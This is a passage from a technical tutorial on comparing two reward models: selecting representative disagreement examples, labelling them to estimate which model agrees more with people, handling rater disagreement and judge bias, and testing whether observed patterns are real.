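| L3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| R1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| R2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.46 |

For a single pair, J is twice its average minus 1, its similarity to itself. L1 has the highest value, 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16, so it becomes the first prototype. For the second, we compute J for L1 together with each remaining pair:

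| Added to L1 | 2 × average similarity to all | Average similarity within the selection | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 or L3 | 0.58 + 0.54 = 1.12 | (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.90 | 0.22 |
| R1 | 0.58 + 0.40 = 0.98 | (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.55 | 0.43 |
| R2 | 0.58 + 0.46 = 1.04 | (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.60 | 0.44 |

L2 and L3 are more typical than either refusal, but they add little once L1 is in the set. R2 becomes the second prototype, narrowly ahead of R1. MMD² falls from 0.34 with L1 alone to 0.06 with L1 and R2.

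The examples that the prototypes leave out are *criticisms*. MMD-critic finds them with what statisticians call a witness function:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all disagreements) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

If we had stopped after selecting L1, R1 would be the first criticism, because its value of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 would be the largest among the four remaining pairs. With both prototypes selected, no remaining pair has a value above 0.04. When MMD-critic selects several criticisms, it adds a term that favours criticisms that differ from each other.

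MMD-critic ranks criticisms by the absolute value of f. When only L1 is selected, L2 and L3 each have a value of −0.26 because the selection over-represents their area, yet they tie with R2 in the ranking. A developer looking for missing kinds of disagreement should keep only the positive values.

The greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as coverage, but only under strict conditions on the kernel. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides about the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, give a sufficient condition. For 1,000 disagreements, it requires the similarity between any two different pairs to be below about one in a billion, so no pair would resemble any other and there would be no groups to find. In practice, the greedy search is a reasonable shortcut without a guarantee.

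### Giving each prototype a weight

MMD-critic has a more practical drawback when the set is very small. Suppose, for simplicity, that pairs of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and pairs of different kinds 0. MMD² is then the sum of the squared gaps between each kind's share of the disagreements and its share of the selection. Ten examples split six, three and one give a perfect 0. With only three examples, we might want one of each kind, which gives

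(0.60 − 0.33)² + (0.30 − 0.33)² + (0.10 − 0.33)² = 0.127

Two examples about length and one about refusals give only 0.016. MMD-critic would therefore include length twice and leave out code, because it can show that a kind of disagreement is common only by repeating it.

*ProtoDash*, a method by Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, removes this limit by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. One example of each kind with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would match the disagreements perfectly. At each step, the method adds the pair with the highest value of

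(average similarity to all disagreements) − (sum of weight × similarity for each prototype so far)

and then recalculates all the weights. In the five-pair example, the prototypes L1 and R2 get weights of 0.51 and 0.36. Divided by their sum, these are 59% and 41%, close to the true split of three to two. Gurumoorthy and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this method that is weaker than 63% but holds for a much wider range of kernels.

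ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one collection to represent another. A developer whose disagreements come from private conversations could select public prompts that represent those disagreements and publish the prompts instead.

### Finding the prompts on which two models differ

The methods so far start with a list of disagreements and then look for groups in it. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, February 2026) looks directly for types of prompt on which two generative models behave differently.

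Both models respond to the same prompts. The method treats each prompt and its output as one item, and defines the similarity of two items as

(similarity of the prompts) × (similarity of the outputs)

so two items are similar only if both parts are. For each model, it then builds a covariance matrix, which summarises the combinations of prompt and output that the model tends to produce, and subtracts one matrix from the other. The eigenvectors of the result are directions that correspond to patterns, and each eigenvalue gives the size of the difference along its direction. If 5% of the first model's items fit a pattern that is distinct from all others and only 1% of the second model's do, the eigenvalue is 0.04. The items that contribute most to the eigenvector show what the pattern is.

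These matrices are too large to handle directly, so Lotfian and colleagues work with an equivalent matrix of similarities between items. For 10,000 prompts, this took about 15 minutes. An approximation that compresses the vectors took from 8 seconds to under 3 minutes, depending on the amount of compression.

Lotfian and colleagues first tested PromptSplit on planted differences. They took 20 prompts for coloured or grey digits, with 1,000 images for each, and made the two sets of images differ on ten of the prompts. The method identified all ten. They then compared the language models Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on 20,000 factual questions. One of the strongest patterns was in questions about which actor played a role. In the four examples shown, Qwen 3 always answered "Morgan Freeman", while Gemma 3 gave four different names. Another was in questions about American presidents, which Qwen 3 often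 answered with "Franklin D. Roosevelt".

PromptSplit needs changes before it can compare reward models, because reward models score answers rather than generate them. If both models score the same answers, their prompts and outputs are identical, so the difference between the matrices is zero. The simplest fix is to treat the answer each model prefers as its output. Where the models agree, their outputs are the same and cancel, so only the disagreements remain.

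This version ignores how strongly each model prefers its answer. It also loses relative properties, since the same answer may be the longer one in one pair and the shorter one in another. Subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one, and using that difference as each model's output, would keep the relative properties. When the models disagree, model A's output is then a vector d and model B's is −d. If similarity is a simple product of vectors, every disagreement cancels too, because covariance is built from products of a vector with itself and (−d) × (−d) equals d × d. The Gaussian kernel that Lotfian and colleagues used avoids this because it treats d and −d as different points.

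A related method, SPEC, uses the same kind of subtraction to compare two embedding models. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) explains that two models' vectors for the same item may differ even in length, so they cannot be compared directly. SPEC instead compares how similar the items are to one another in each model, and finds items that one model groups together and the other does not. A developer could apply it to the internal layers of two reward models, but two models can represent answers differently and still give them the same scores.

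Before relying on any of these adaptations, a developer should check that it can find a known disagreement. For example, one could copy a reward model's scores, reverse the copy's preferences on every medical prompt, and check that the method finds those prompts when it compares the copy with the original.

### Whether selected examples help people

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which four men assigned photographs of animals to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. To learn what each group looked like, they saw one of four kinds of display. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three of which were practice.

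| What participants saw | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The gap between prototypes and random images is encouraging, particularly because participants did no better with all the images than with a random few. But the study had only 72 answers, or about 18 per display, so the advantage of adding criticisms comes to about two answers. The number of participants is also uncertain, since Kim and colleagues give it as three in their slides. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), which published the paper, noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well.

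A larger study, *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022), is closer to the problem of comparing two models. It uses short video summaries to show how two computer agents differ. One agent plays a game, and at every step the program checks what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, the program lets each continue for a few steps and records both. It scores each end point by adding up both agents' rescaled value estimates, ranks the disagreements by the difference between the two scores, and picks the top five. To avoid repetition, it skips any clip that starts or ends in the same place as another, or overlaps too much with it. Amitai and Amir compared these summaries with those from an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises each agent separately by showing its most important decisions.

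In the first experiment, 74 people recruited online tried to identify the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents used had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three comparisons. Some of those who saw the separate summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

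The second experiment gave weaker results. Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which of two driving agents gave more priority to a trait such as speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better than separate summaries in one of two comparisons, mainly because the separate summary of one agent happened to show that agent only in the bottom lane. In the other comparison, they did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. This fits the distinction between a set that represents the disagreements and one that represents a model's general pattern. Disagreements helped people find the better agent, but they weren't clearly better for learning what an agent is usually like.

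Even in the first result, part of the improvement could come from the layout rather than the selection, because the disagreement videos showed both agents on screen together, starting from the same situation, and the HIGHLIGHTS videos did not. Amitai and Amir also left the sorting of disagreements into types to future work, so neither experiment tests whether covering the different kinds helps.

Contrast can also make an explanation harder to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to use a decision tree to predict an agent's next move in a maze. Some trees gave every move. Others, the contrastive trees, gave a move only where the agent differed from a strategy that participants had memorised, and elsewhere indicated that it followed that strategy. The 51 people who passed the practice questions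 (36 did not) never did significantly better with the contrastive trees, even when those trees were much smaller. They were slower with them when both trees were large or when the contrastive tree was the larger one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that having to remember the other strategy may have caused the difficulty. It therefore seems best to print both reward models' preferences on every example, rather than describe one model only by how it differs from the other.

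### Putting the set together

The right number of examples depends on how many kinds of disagreement there are. One way to choose it is to add prototypes until the next one covers few new pairs, or, with ProtoDash, until the improvement falls below a fixed threshold. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work on nameable features, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Disagreements between two models might be more or less varied, but up to ten kinds is a reasonable first guess. Two examples of each kind are better than one, because the answers in a single pair usually differ in several ways at once, as the two about boiling an egg did, and with a second example the reader can look for what the two have in common.

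Each prototype should be reported with the share of disagreements it represents. These shares come from assigning each disagreement to its nearest prototype, or to "not covered" if even that prototype is beyond a set distance. A large uncovered group is worth reporting, and the criticisms are a good place to start reading it. The shares describe the pool under one measure of similarity and don't show which model is right.

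Including a few examples on which the models agree helps show where a disagreement stops. For each prototype, a developer can look for the most similar pair on which both models prefer the same answer. If model A prefers the short answer about why leaves change colour but agrees with model B in preferring the long one about photosynthesis, it doesn't simply prefer short answers.

To test which groups are stable, one can repeat the selection on ten random halves of the disagreements and count how often each prototype has a close match in the new set. The exact pairs will change, since near-ties like the one between R1 and R2 can go either way, but the kinds of disagreement they represent should mostly stay the same. A group with 100 pairs will have about 50 in each half and should usually reappear, while a group with ten will have about five and may not. Changing the embedding model is another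 useful check, because a group that appears with only one embedding may reflect that embedding more than the reward models.

A page for the opening example might begin like this, with invented pairs. Each percentage is a model's Bradley-Terry probability for the answer it scores higher.

| Stands for | Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Model X | Model Y | Similar pair on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
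| 60% | Why do leaves change colour? | One sentence | Four paragraphs | 1 (81%) | 2 (74%) | What is photosynthesis? Both prefer four paragraphs. |
| 30% | How do I pick the lock on my own shed? | Instructions | Refusal | 2 (93%) | 1 (88%) | How do I pick my neighbour's lock? Both prefer a refusal. |
| 10% | Write a function that reverses a string. | Code with comments | Code alone | 2 (66%) | 1 (70%) | Write a function that sorts a list. Both prefer comments. |

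The real page would print the answers in full. The labels X and Y hide which model is which, because a reader who knows that one is newer or leads a benchmark may make excuses for it. Each label should refer to the same model throughout so that the reader can learn each model's pattern. The answers in each pair should appear in random order. Grouping the pairs required putting one model's preferred answer first, and keeping that order would reveal the model's choice. Readers can write down how they think X and Y differ before they learn the names.

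## Labelling the selected pairs and estimating which model agrees more with people

After studying such a page, a reader may be able to describe how X and Y differ, but not which agrees more with people. Answering that requires human labels. If the only question is which model is more accurate, people can label only the pairs on which the models disagree.

### Why agreements cancel out

Call the two models A and B, and let d be the disagreement rate. When both models prefer the same answer, they are right or wrong together. Let c be the share of agreements on which they are right. When they prefer different answers, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of disagreements on which A is right, which leaves 1 − a for B. Leaving tied scores aside, the pairwise accuracies are:

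accuracy of A = (1 − d) × c + d × a

accuracy of B = (1 − d) × c + d × (1 − a)

The first term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

The gap in accuracy is therefore the disagreement rate d times the difference between the models' success rates on disagreements. The models' scores give d without labels, so only a is unknown.

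*Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave formulas for judging whether two proportions measured on the same cases really differ. The test now called McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two outcomes differ.

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived a rule for choosing which items to label when comparing two models on a fixed budget. The rule favours items on which the models' errors probably differ. When there are two classes and no way to guess which model is right, it reduces to drawing uniformly at random from the items on which the models disagree. On tasks such as spam filtering, their method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling from the whole pool to pick the better model equally often. Simplified versions of the rule did almost as well as the full one.

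### What 200 labels can show

Suppose the models disagree on 12% of a pool of 10,000 pairs, which is 1,200 pairs. A developer draws 200 of these at random and has people label them. A is right on 116 and B on 84, so a is 0.58:

gap = 0.12 × (2 × 0.58 − 1) = 0.019

standard error of a = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.035

95% interval = 0.019 ± 1.96 × 0.12 × 2 × 0.035 = 0.019 ± 0.016

A picks the preferred answer on 58% of the pairs where the two models disagree, but over all pairs it does so only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other model. The interval for this lead is about 0.3 to 3.6 points.

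If the developer had drawn the 200 pairs from the whole pool, the models would have disagreed on only about 24 of them. The interval would have been about ±4.8 points (1.96 × √(0.12/200)), too wide to show which model agrees more with people. Matching the precision of the first design would have taken about 1,700 labels.

If the pool is a sample of a much larger stream of prompts, d is also an estimate. With 10,000 pairs, d is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, which changes the estimated gap by only 0.1 points.

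### Why the ten most extreme pairs won't do

The calculation depends on drawing the labelled pairs at random from the disagreements. Suppose the developer instead labels the ten disagreements with the largest discrepancy, and A wins all ten. Setting a to 1 would give A a lead of 12 points, but if B is right on all 1,190 unlabelled disagreements, B leads by 11.8 points. Before any labelling, the gap could have been anywhere from 12 points in B's favour to 12 in A's, so the ten labels have barely narrowed the range.

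Hand-picked examples have the same problem, and so do the prototypes from the previous section, even when each is reported with the share of disagreements it represents. If one prototype represents 60% of the disagreements, applying its label to all 720 pairs assumes that people would judge them all the same way, which similarity between the pairs doesn't guarantee.

A developer can still favour striking pairs, as long as every disagreement has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Each label then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so a pair with a one in ten chance counts for ten pairs. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

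gap = (1 / pairs in pool) × sum of (verdict / chance of selection)

The verdict is +1 if A is right and −1 if B is right. In an invented case, the developer labels half of the disagreements with a large discrepancy and a tenth of the rest:

| Discrepancy | Disagreements | Labelled | A right | B right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 2 |
| Small | 1,000 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 |

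A simple count puts B ahead by 105 to 95. With the weights, A is right on an estimated 2 × 30 + 10 × 65 = 710 disagreements and B on 490, so A leads by 220 pairs in 10,000, or 2.2 percentage points. B is better on the sharpest disagreements, but these are much rarer than the milder ones.

The weights widen the interval to ±1.9 points, compared with ±1.6 for an even draw of 200, but they give the developer 100 strong disagreements to read. It is best not to give any pair a very small chance of selection, because if that pair is drawn, its label counts for hundreds of pairs and can swing the result.

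The developer can also include the ten most extreme pairs in such a design by labelling all ten, each with a weight of 1, and drawing another 190 at random from the remaining 1,190, each with a weight of about 6.3.

### DISCERN and the freedom to stop early

Labels usually arrive in batches, so a developer can check the results after each batch and stop as soon as one model is clearly ahead. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this repeated checking. If the two models are equally good and the developer checks the interval after every 20 labels, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner within 200 labels is about 19% rather than 5%.

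*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a procedure for checking that an updated model is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point. Its first step uses no labels. The difference in accuracy between the two models can't exceed the rate at which they disagree, so the update passes if that rate is reliably below the tolerance.

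Otherwise, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements, weights the verdicts as above, and computes a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, built so that there is a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true gap. The developer can therefore check the interval and stop at any time. Another model may choose which disagreements are more likely to get a label. Bad choices waste labels but don't invalidate the result.

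The decision to label an item must not depend on what the label will be. Balachandran describes a team that reviews an item because a user complained about it. Such items are more likely to be failures, so the estimate would be biased.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models. The intervals contained the true gap throughout all but one of the 4,290 simulated audits in the main set. Of 1,672 audits in which the update was within the tolerance, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the disagreement rate was too high to avoid labelling, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 when the labels were spread evenly over all the data.

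This fits the theory, in which the number of labels needed grows with d²/tolerance² for DISCERN and with d/tolerance² for a method that ignores disagreements. DISCERN therefore needs fewer labels by a factor of roughly 1/d. For d = 0.12, that factor is about 8, close to the ratio of 1,700 to 200 in the earlier example.

All the tests were classification tasks, including sentiment, document types and images, and the largest language models had 1.4 billion parameters. Balachandran also states that the main guarantees exclude preference and reward losses (penalties for error). They are excluded because two models can agree on which answer is better and still have different losses, so their agreements no longer cancel. For example, if both prefer the answer people chose, one by a margin of 3 and the other by a margin of 1, their Bradley-Terry losses are 0.05 and 0.31.

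Pairwise accuracy against a fixed label doesn't have this problem. The prediction is "answer 1" or "answer 2", each pair has one label that applies to both models, and the loss is 0 or 1. Two models that make the same prediction on a pair must therefore have the same loss, as DISCERN assumes. DISCERN should then work for comparing the accuracy of reward models, although Balachandran didn't test any.

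The assumption would fail if people judged each model separately, because they could then label the same choice differently. Each pair must have one label that applies to both models, and raters shouldn't see which model preferred which answer.

Balachandran proves a looser result for losses that depend on scores. For the Bradley-Terry penalty, it implies that two models' average penalties differ by at most the average absolute difference between their margins.

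### Errors that both models share

Disagreements can show which model is better, but not whether either is any good. In the example with 200 labels, A's accuracy could be almost anything, depending on how often the models are right when they agree:

| Both right, as a share of agreements | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Both wrong, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 4.4% |
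| 80% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 35.2% |

A leads by 1.9 points in every row before rounding. Choosing A over B removes a noticeable part of the error in the first row but hardly matters in the last, where the developer should probably look for a third model.

Labelling a random sample of agreements shows which row applies. If both models are right on 80 of 100 such pairs, the second row is the best estimate, and A's accuracy is about 77%, give or take 7 points. This is much less precise than the estimate of the gap, but precise enough to rule out the other two rows. By this estimate, B also makes more than three quarters of A's errors, and a method that selects only disagreements could not have found these shared errors.

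The 20 pairs that both models got wrong are worth reading to look for a common cause. For example, if the models preferred the longer answer in most of these pairs, they may share a bias towards length.

Finding more shared errors is harder, because neither model's preference helps identify them. *Active Testing* (2021) addresses a similar difficulty in estimating a single model's accuracy from few labels. It reports that a suitable second model can be crucial for guessing which items are worth labelling, and that relying on the tested model alone works less well. Here, a third reward model could play that role. The developer would sample more heavily from pairs where the two models agree but the third prefers the other answer, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

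### How much a single label is worth

A label is one person's choice on one occasion, and the same person may choose differently later, although we have treated labels as correct so far. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models use what they remember about people, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

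Suppose that people have a settled preference on each pair and that each judgement matches it 80% of the time. Two judgements would then match each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the study. If the slips have nothing to do with which model is right, they shrink the gap:

observed gap = (1 − 2 × slip rate) × gap without slips

With a slip rate of 20%, the observed gap is 60% of the gap without slips, so A's observed lead of 1.9 points would be 3.2 points without them. Random slips can hide a difference between models, but they don't systematically favour the worse one.

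Raters may not have a settled preference, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices reflect a weak preference that depends on context, and others no preference at all. A developer should therefore find out which kind of choice each label records before combining labels. Asking some raters to label the same pair twice is a cheap way to start.

Letting raters declare a tie also helps. Suppose they favour A's choice on 96 of the 200 disagreements, B's on 64, and neither on 40. A tie counts as 0, so the gap is 0.12 × (96 − 64)/200 = 1.9 points, as before. A common mistake would be to drop the ties and divide by 160 but still multiply by 12%, which would raise the gap to 2.4 points.

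### Several raters, and two ways to count them

With a fixed number of judgements, one rater per pair gives the most precise estimate of how often each model matches a typical rater. For instance, judging 600 pairs once each gives a more precise estimate than judging 200 pairs three times each. But single judgements can't show which pairs people disagree about, so it makes sense to give a random subset of the pairs to several raters.

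The developer must then decide how to combine the labellers' choices. In a hypothetical example, five people judge each of 100 pairs on which models A and B disagree. On 60 of the pairs, three of the five people agree with A. On the other 40, all five agree with B.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | 60% | 40% |
| Share of all judgements | 36% | 64% |

Model A wins under majority vote because a 3–2 split counts as much as a unanimous choice, but model B wins if every judgement counts equally. The first method measures how often a model agrees with the majority, and the second measures how often it agrees with a person picked at random. Pairs on which the two models agree don't affect the difference between their scores under either method, since both models get the same credit.

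*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the shares of raters as "soft labels", with training on majority votes as a baseline. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups, as well as work that treats the choice of method as a normative decision. When comparing two models, it is easy to report both counts and important to know about a reversal like the one above.

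Averages can also hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose the 200 labels came from two groups that each judged a random half of the pairs. A could match the first group's labels on 70 of 100 pairs and the second group's on 46 of 100, for the same total of 116. A would then lead by 4.8 points for the first group and trail B by 1.0 for the second. The uncertainty is a little over 2 points for each group, so A's lead in the first is clear, but B's lead in the second could be chance.

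### How often raters disagree

Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* examines two datasets with repeated human judgements. In MultiPref, where people compare two answers, raters took opposite sides on which answer was better overall for 46% of the pairs, but they were fully consistent on harmlessness for 87%. In HelpSteer2, where people rate single answers from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of the answers.

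Disagreement among people limits how well any reward model can score. If people split 60–40 on every pair where A and B disagree, a model that always sides with the majority will match only 60% of individual labels. A's 58% would then be close to the best possible score, even though it looks little better than chance. This limit is easy to overestimate with few raters. If three raters choose at random, the majority will still contain 75% of them on average.

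An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half dislike. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* instead produces a distribution of possible scores. On HelpSteer2, this distribution had separate clusters for 63% of the answers that got both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those that raters scored similarly. The clusters are therefore only a rough guide to which pairs need several raters.

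In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They then compared the average human preference with the scores of six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The correlation was substantially lower on pairs the raters disagreed on and on pairs that many raters considered similar in quality.

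Part of this drop is expected, because average preferences that are all close to zero vary less, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The finding still matters for comparing two reward models, because their disagreements may well be concentrated on such pairs. A developer could then spend most of the labelling budget on questions where people have no shared preference to match. A small pilot with several raters per pair would show how common such pairs are.

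### Language models as adjudicators

Using a language model as the adjudicator is much cheaper than paying people, but it introduces another set of tastes. Agreement between several language models is not enough to show that their verdicts are reliable. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four of them assessed answers to legal questions. On whether an answer was faithful to its sources, two judges gave the same verdict 84.3% of the time on average. However, most answers received the same verdict, so judges choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed 74.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

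kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.843 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four judges were almost interchangeable on answer behaviour, which includes whether the answer attempted a response (kappa 0.998), but much less so on correctness (0.77).

An adjudicator that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. In the competition between ten reward models, researchers confirmed 94.5% of the adjudicator's verdicts that they checked. Suppose an adjudicator is this accurate on the disagreements between A and B, but all of its errors favour B. A's measured success rate would fall from 58% to 52.5%, and its measured lead from 1.9 points to 0.6. With 90% accuracy and the same one-sided errors, B would appear better than A.

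A small number of human labels can correct such a bias. The adjudicator labels all 1,200 disagreements, people label a random 200 of them, and the gap between human and adjudicator results on those 200 is added to the adjudicator's overall result. Suppose the adjudicator favours A on 52% of all the disagreements, but on the 200 with human labels it favours A on 50% and people favour A on 58%. The corrected figure is 52% + (58% − 50%) = 60%, which gives A a lead of 0.12 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

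If the adjudicator and the human raters differ on only 20 of the 200 pairs, the interval shrinks from about ±1.6 points to ±1.0. This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the adjudicator's labels to reduce random error and the human ratings to remove the adjudicator's bias.

The saving depends on which examples people label. Balachandran tested a similar correction with human labels on agreements as well as disagreements. Across 29 model updates, the correction needed a median of 2,845 labels, more than the 2,098 needed without an adjudicator.

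### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Two reward models can also share a bias towards some people's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on multiple-choice questions, including some from opinion surveys of Americans. Each model scored every answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who gave each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

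On the PRISM dataset, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Yet the models tended to match the same groups best. When Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well each model matched them, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for groups defined by income and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

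The scale of the scores may explain part of these results. Elle's conversion uses the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. Scores on a larger scale push the percentages towards a single answer, which could raise or lower the model's match with a group. A model whose scores barely differ would give nearly equal percentages, so it would best match the groups whose opinions are most divided. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even if they preferred different answers. Repeating the analysis with all scores on a common scale would test this.

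Other results in the study don't depend on the scale, because they use only each model's highest-scoring answer. On a test of social stereotypes, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about certain other groups. Adding a description of a person to the prompt, or an instruction to answer as a member of a group, didn't reliably improve the match with that group. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

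If A and B both favour one group's opinions, many of the affected pairs will be agreements, which don't change the gap in accuracy between the models. A developer concerned about a particular group therefore needs its members to label a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements. If both models are right on 80% of agreements, an estimate of that share from 50 agreements per group has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large difference between two groups, but not a small one.

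## Testing whether a pattern in the examples is real and matters in training

Labels can show that one model agrees with people more than the other does, but not why. Readers look for patterns in the selected pairs to explain the difference, and with only a few pairs it is easy to see patterns that aren't there. For example, a reader who sees three disagreements in which model X prefers the shorter answer might conclude that X has a length bias.

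Chance alone could produce this pattern. If length had nothing to do with the disagreements, X would still prefer the shorter answer in all three pairs, or the longer answer in all three, a quarter of the time. If readers could notice any of ten unrelated attributes, such as tone, lists or examples, at least one would show the same consistency across all three pairs 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

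Even a real pattern doesn't show which model has the bias. When the models disagree and X prefers the shorter answer, Y must prefer the longer one, so the three pairs are equally good evidence that Y favours long answers. Counting the agreements as well helps, as in this invented pool:

| | Pairs | X prefers the shorter answer | Y prefers the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 1,200 | 840 (70%) | 360 (30%) |
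| Agreements | 8,800 | 3,520 (40%) | 3,520 (40%) |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 4,360 (44%) | 3,880 (39%) |

X prefers the shorter answer on 70% of the disagreements, but the longer one on most pairs in the pool. If people prefer the shorter answer on about 44% of pairs, Y is the model that prefers longer answers too often.

### Finding a pattern in one half and counting it in the other

A fairer test uses different pairs to find a pattern and to check it. The developer draws disagreements at random and splits them in half. Readers see only the first half and write each pattern they find as a rule that someone else could apply without seeing the scores, such as "X prefers the answer with fewer words when the lengths differ by at least a fifth". They count how often each rule holds in the second half.

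With five rules and 20 new pairs, the counts might look like this:

| X prefers the answer that… | Pairs out of 20 | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| is shorter | 17 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| expresses no doubt | 16 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| contains no list | 15 | 0.041 | 0.03 |
| gives an example | 12 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| opens with a greeting | 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if X were equally likely to prefer either answer. The limits come from the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which adjusts for the number of patterns tried. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, gives the i-th a limit of 0.05 × i/m, and keeps every pattern up to the last one that is within its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the patterns it keeps should be false. Here it keeps the first two. The rule about lists, which holds in 15 of 20 pairs, would look convincing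 if it were the only rule tried.

A program can check a rule about length on every remaining disagreement, because measuring length needs no human labels. Small samples are necessary only for rules that require judgement, such as whether an answer is evasive. If all the pairs came from the top of a list sorted by discrepancy, both halves contain only extreme pairs, so confirming the pattern in the second half shows only that it holds for such pairs.

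A pattern that passes may still not be the reason for the preference. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show in *UNMASK* how often this happens with text classifiers. They have a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. They then test each pattern's link with the labels on one part of the data, apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method, and repeat the test on the other part. Finally, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's predictions shift, the classifier depends on the pattern.

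Ten patterns passed the counting stages on a task about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edits showed that the classifier BERT depended on nine of them, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, depended on only six. One pattern with a very strong link to the labels affected neither model. On two tasks about positive and negative sentiment, none of the 13 patterns tested by editing had an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words such as "wonderful" go with positive labels because they express positive sentiment.

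They also ran the counting stages on RewardBench 2, where apologetic refusals were very strongly linked to the labels in the safety section. They tested no reward model, so this result describes only the benchmark. To study two reward models, a developer could replace the label with X's preference on each disagreement, edit the answers with the rewriting methods described earlier, and measure the difference between the edit's effects on the two models' scores. If shortening an answer raises X's score by 0.5 standard deviations and Y's by 0.4, length explains little of their disagreement, even though it affects both scores.

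### "Love", "Freedom" and a controlled experiment

One line of research began with a striking example and ended with a controlled test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Brian Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used them to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one). There were about 128,000 such answers for models built on the language model Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

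Two of the models came from the same developer and had the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. This is too little evidence to conclude that Gemma-based models value relationships and Llama-based models value independence, because it comes from one prompt and two models, which also differed in size (2 and 3 billion parameters). Comparing only the top words also overstates the contrast. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.359 and "LOVE" at 3.250, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of only 53% that "freedom" is preferred.

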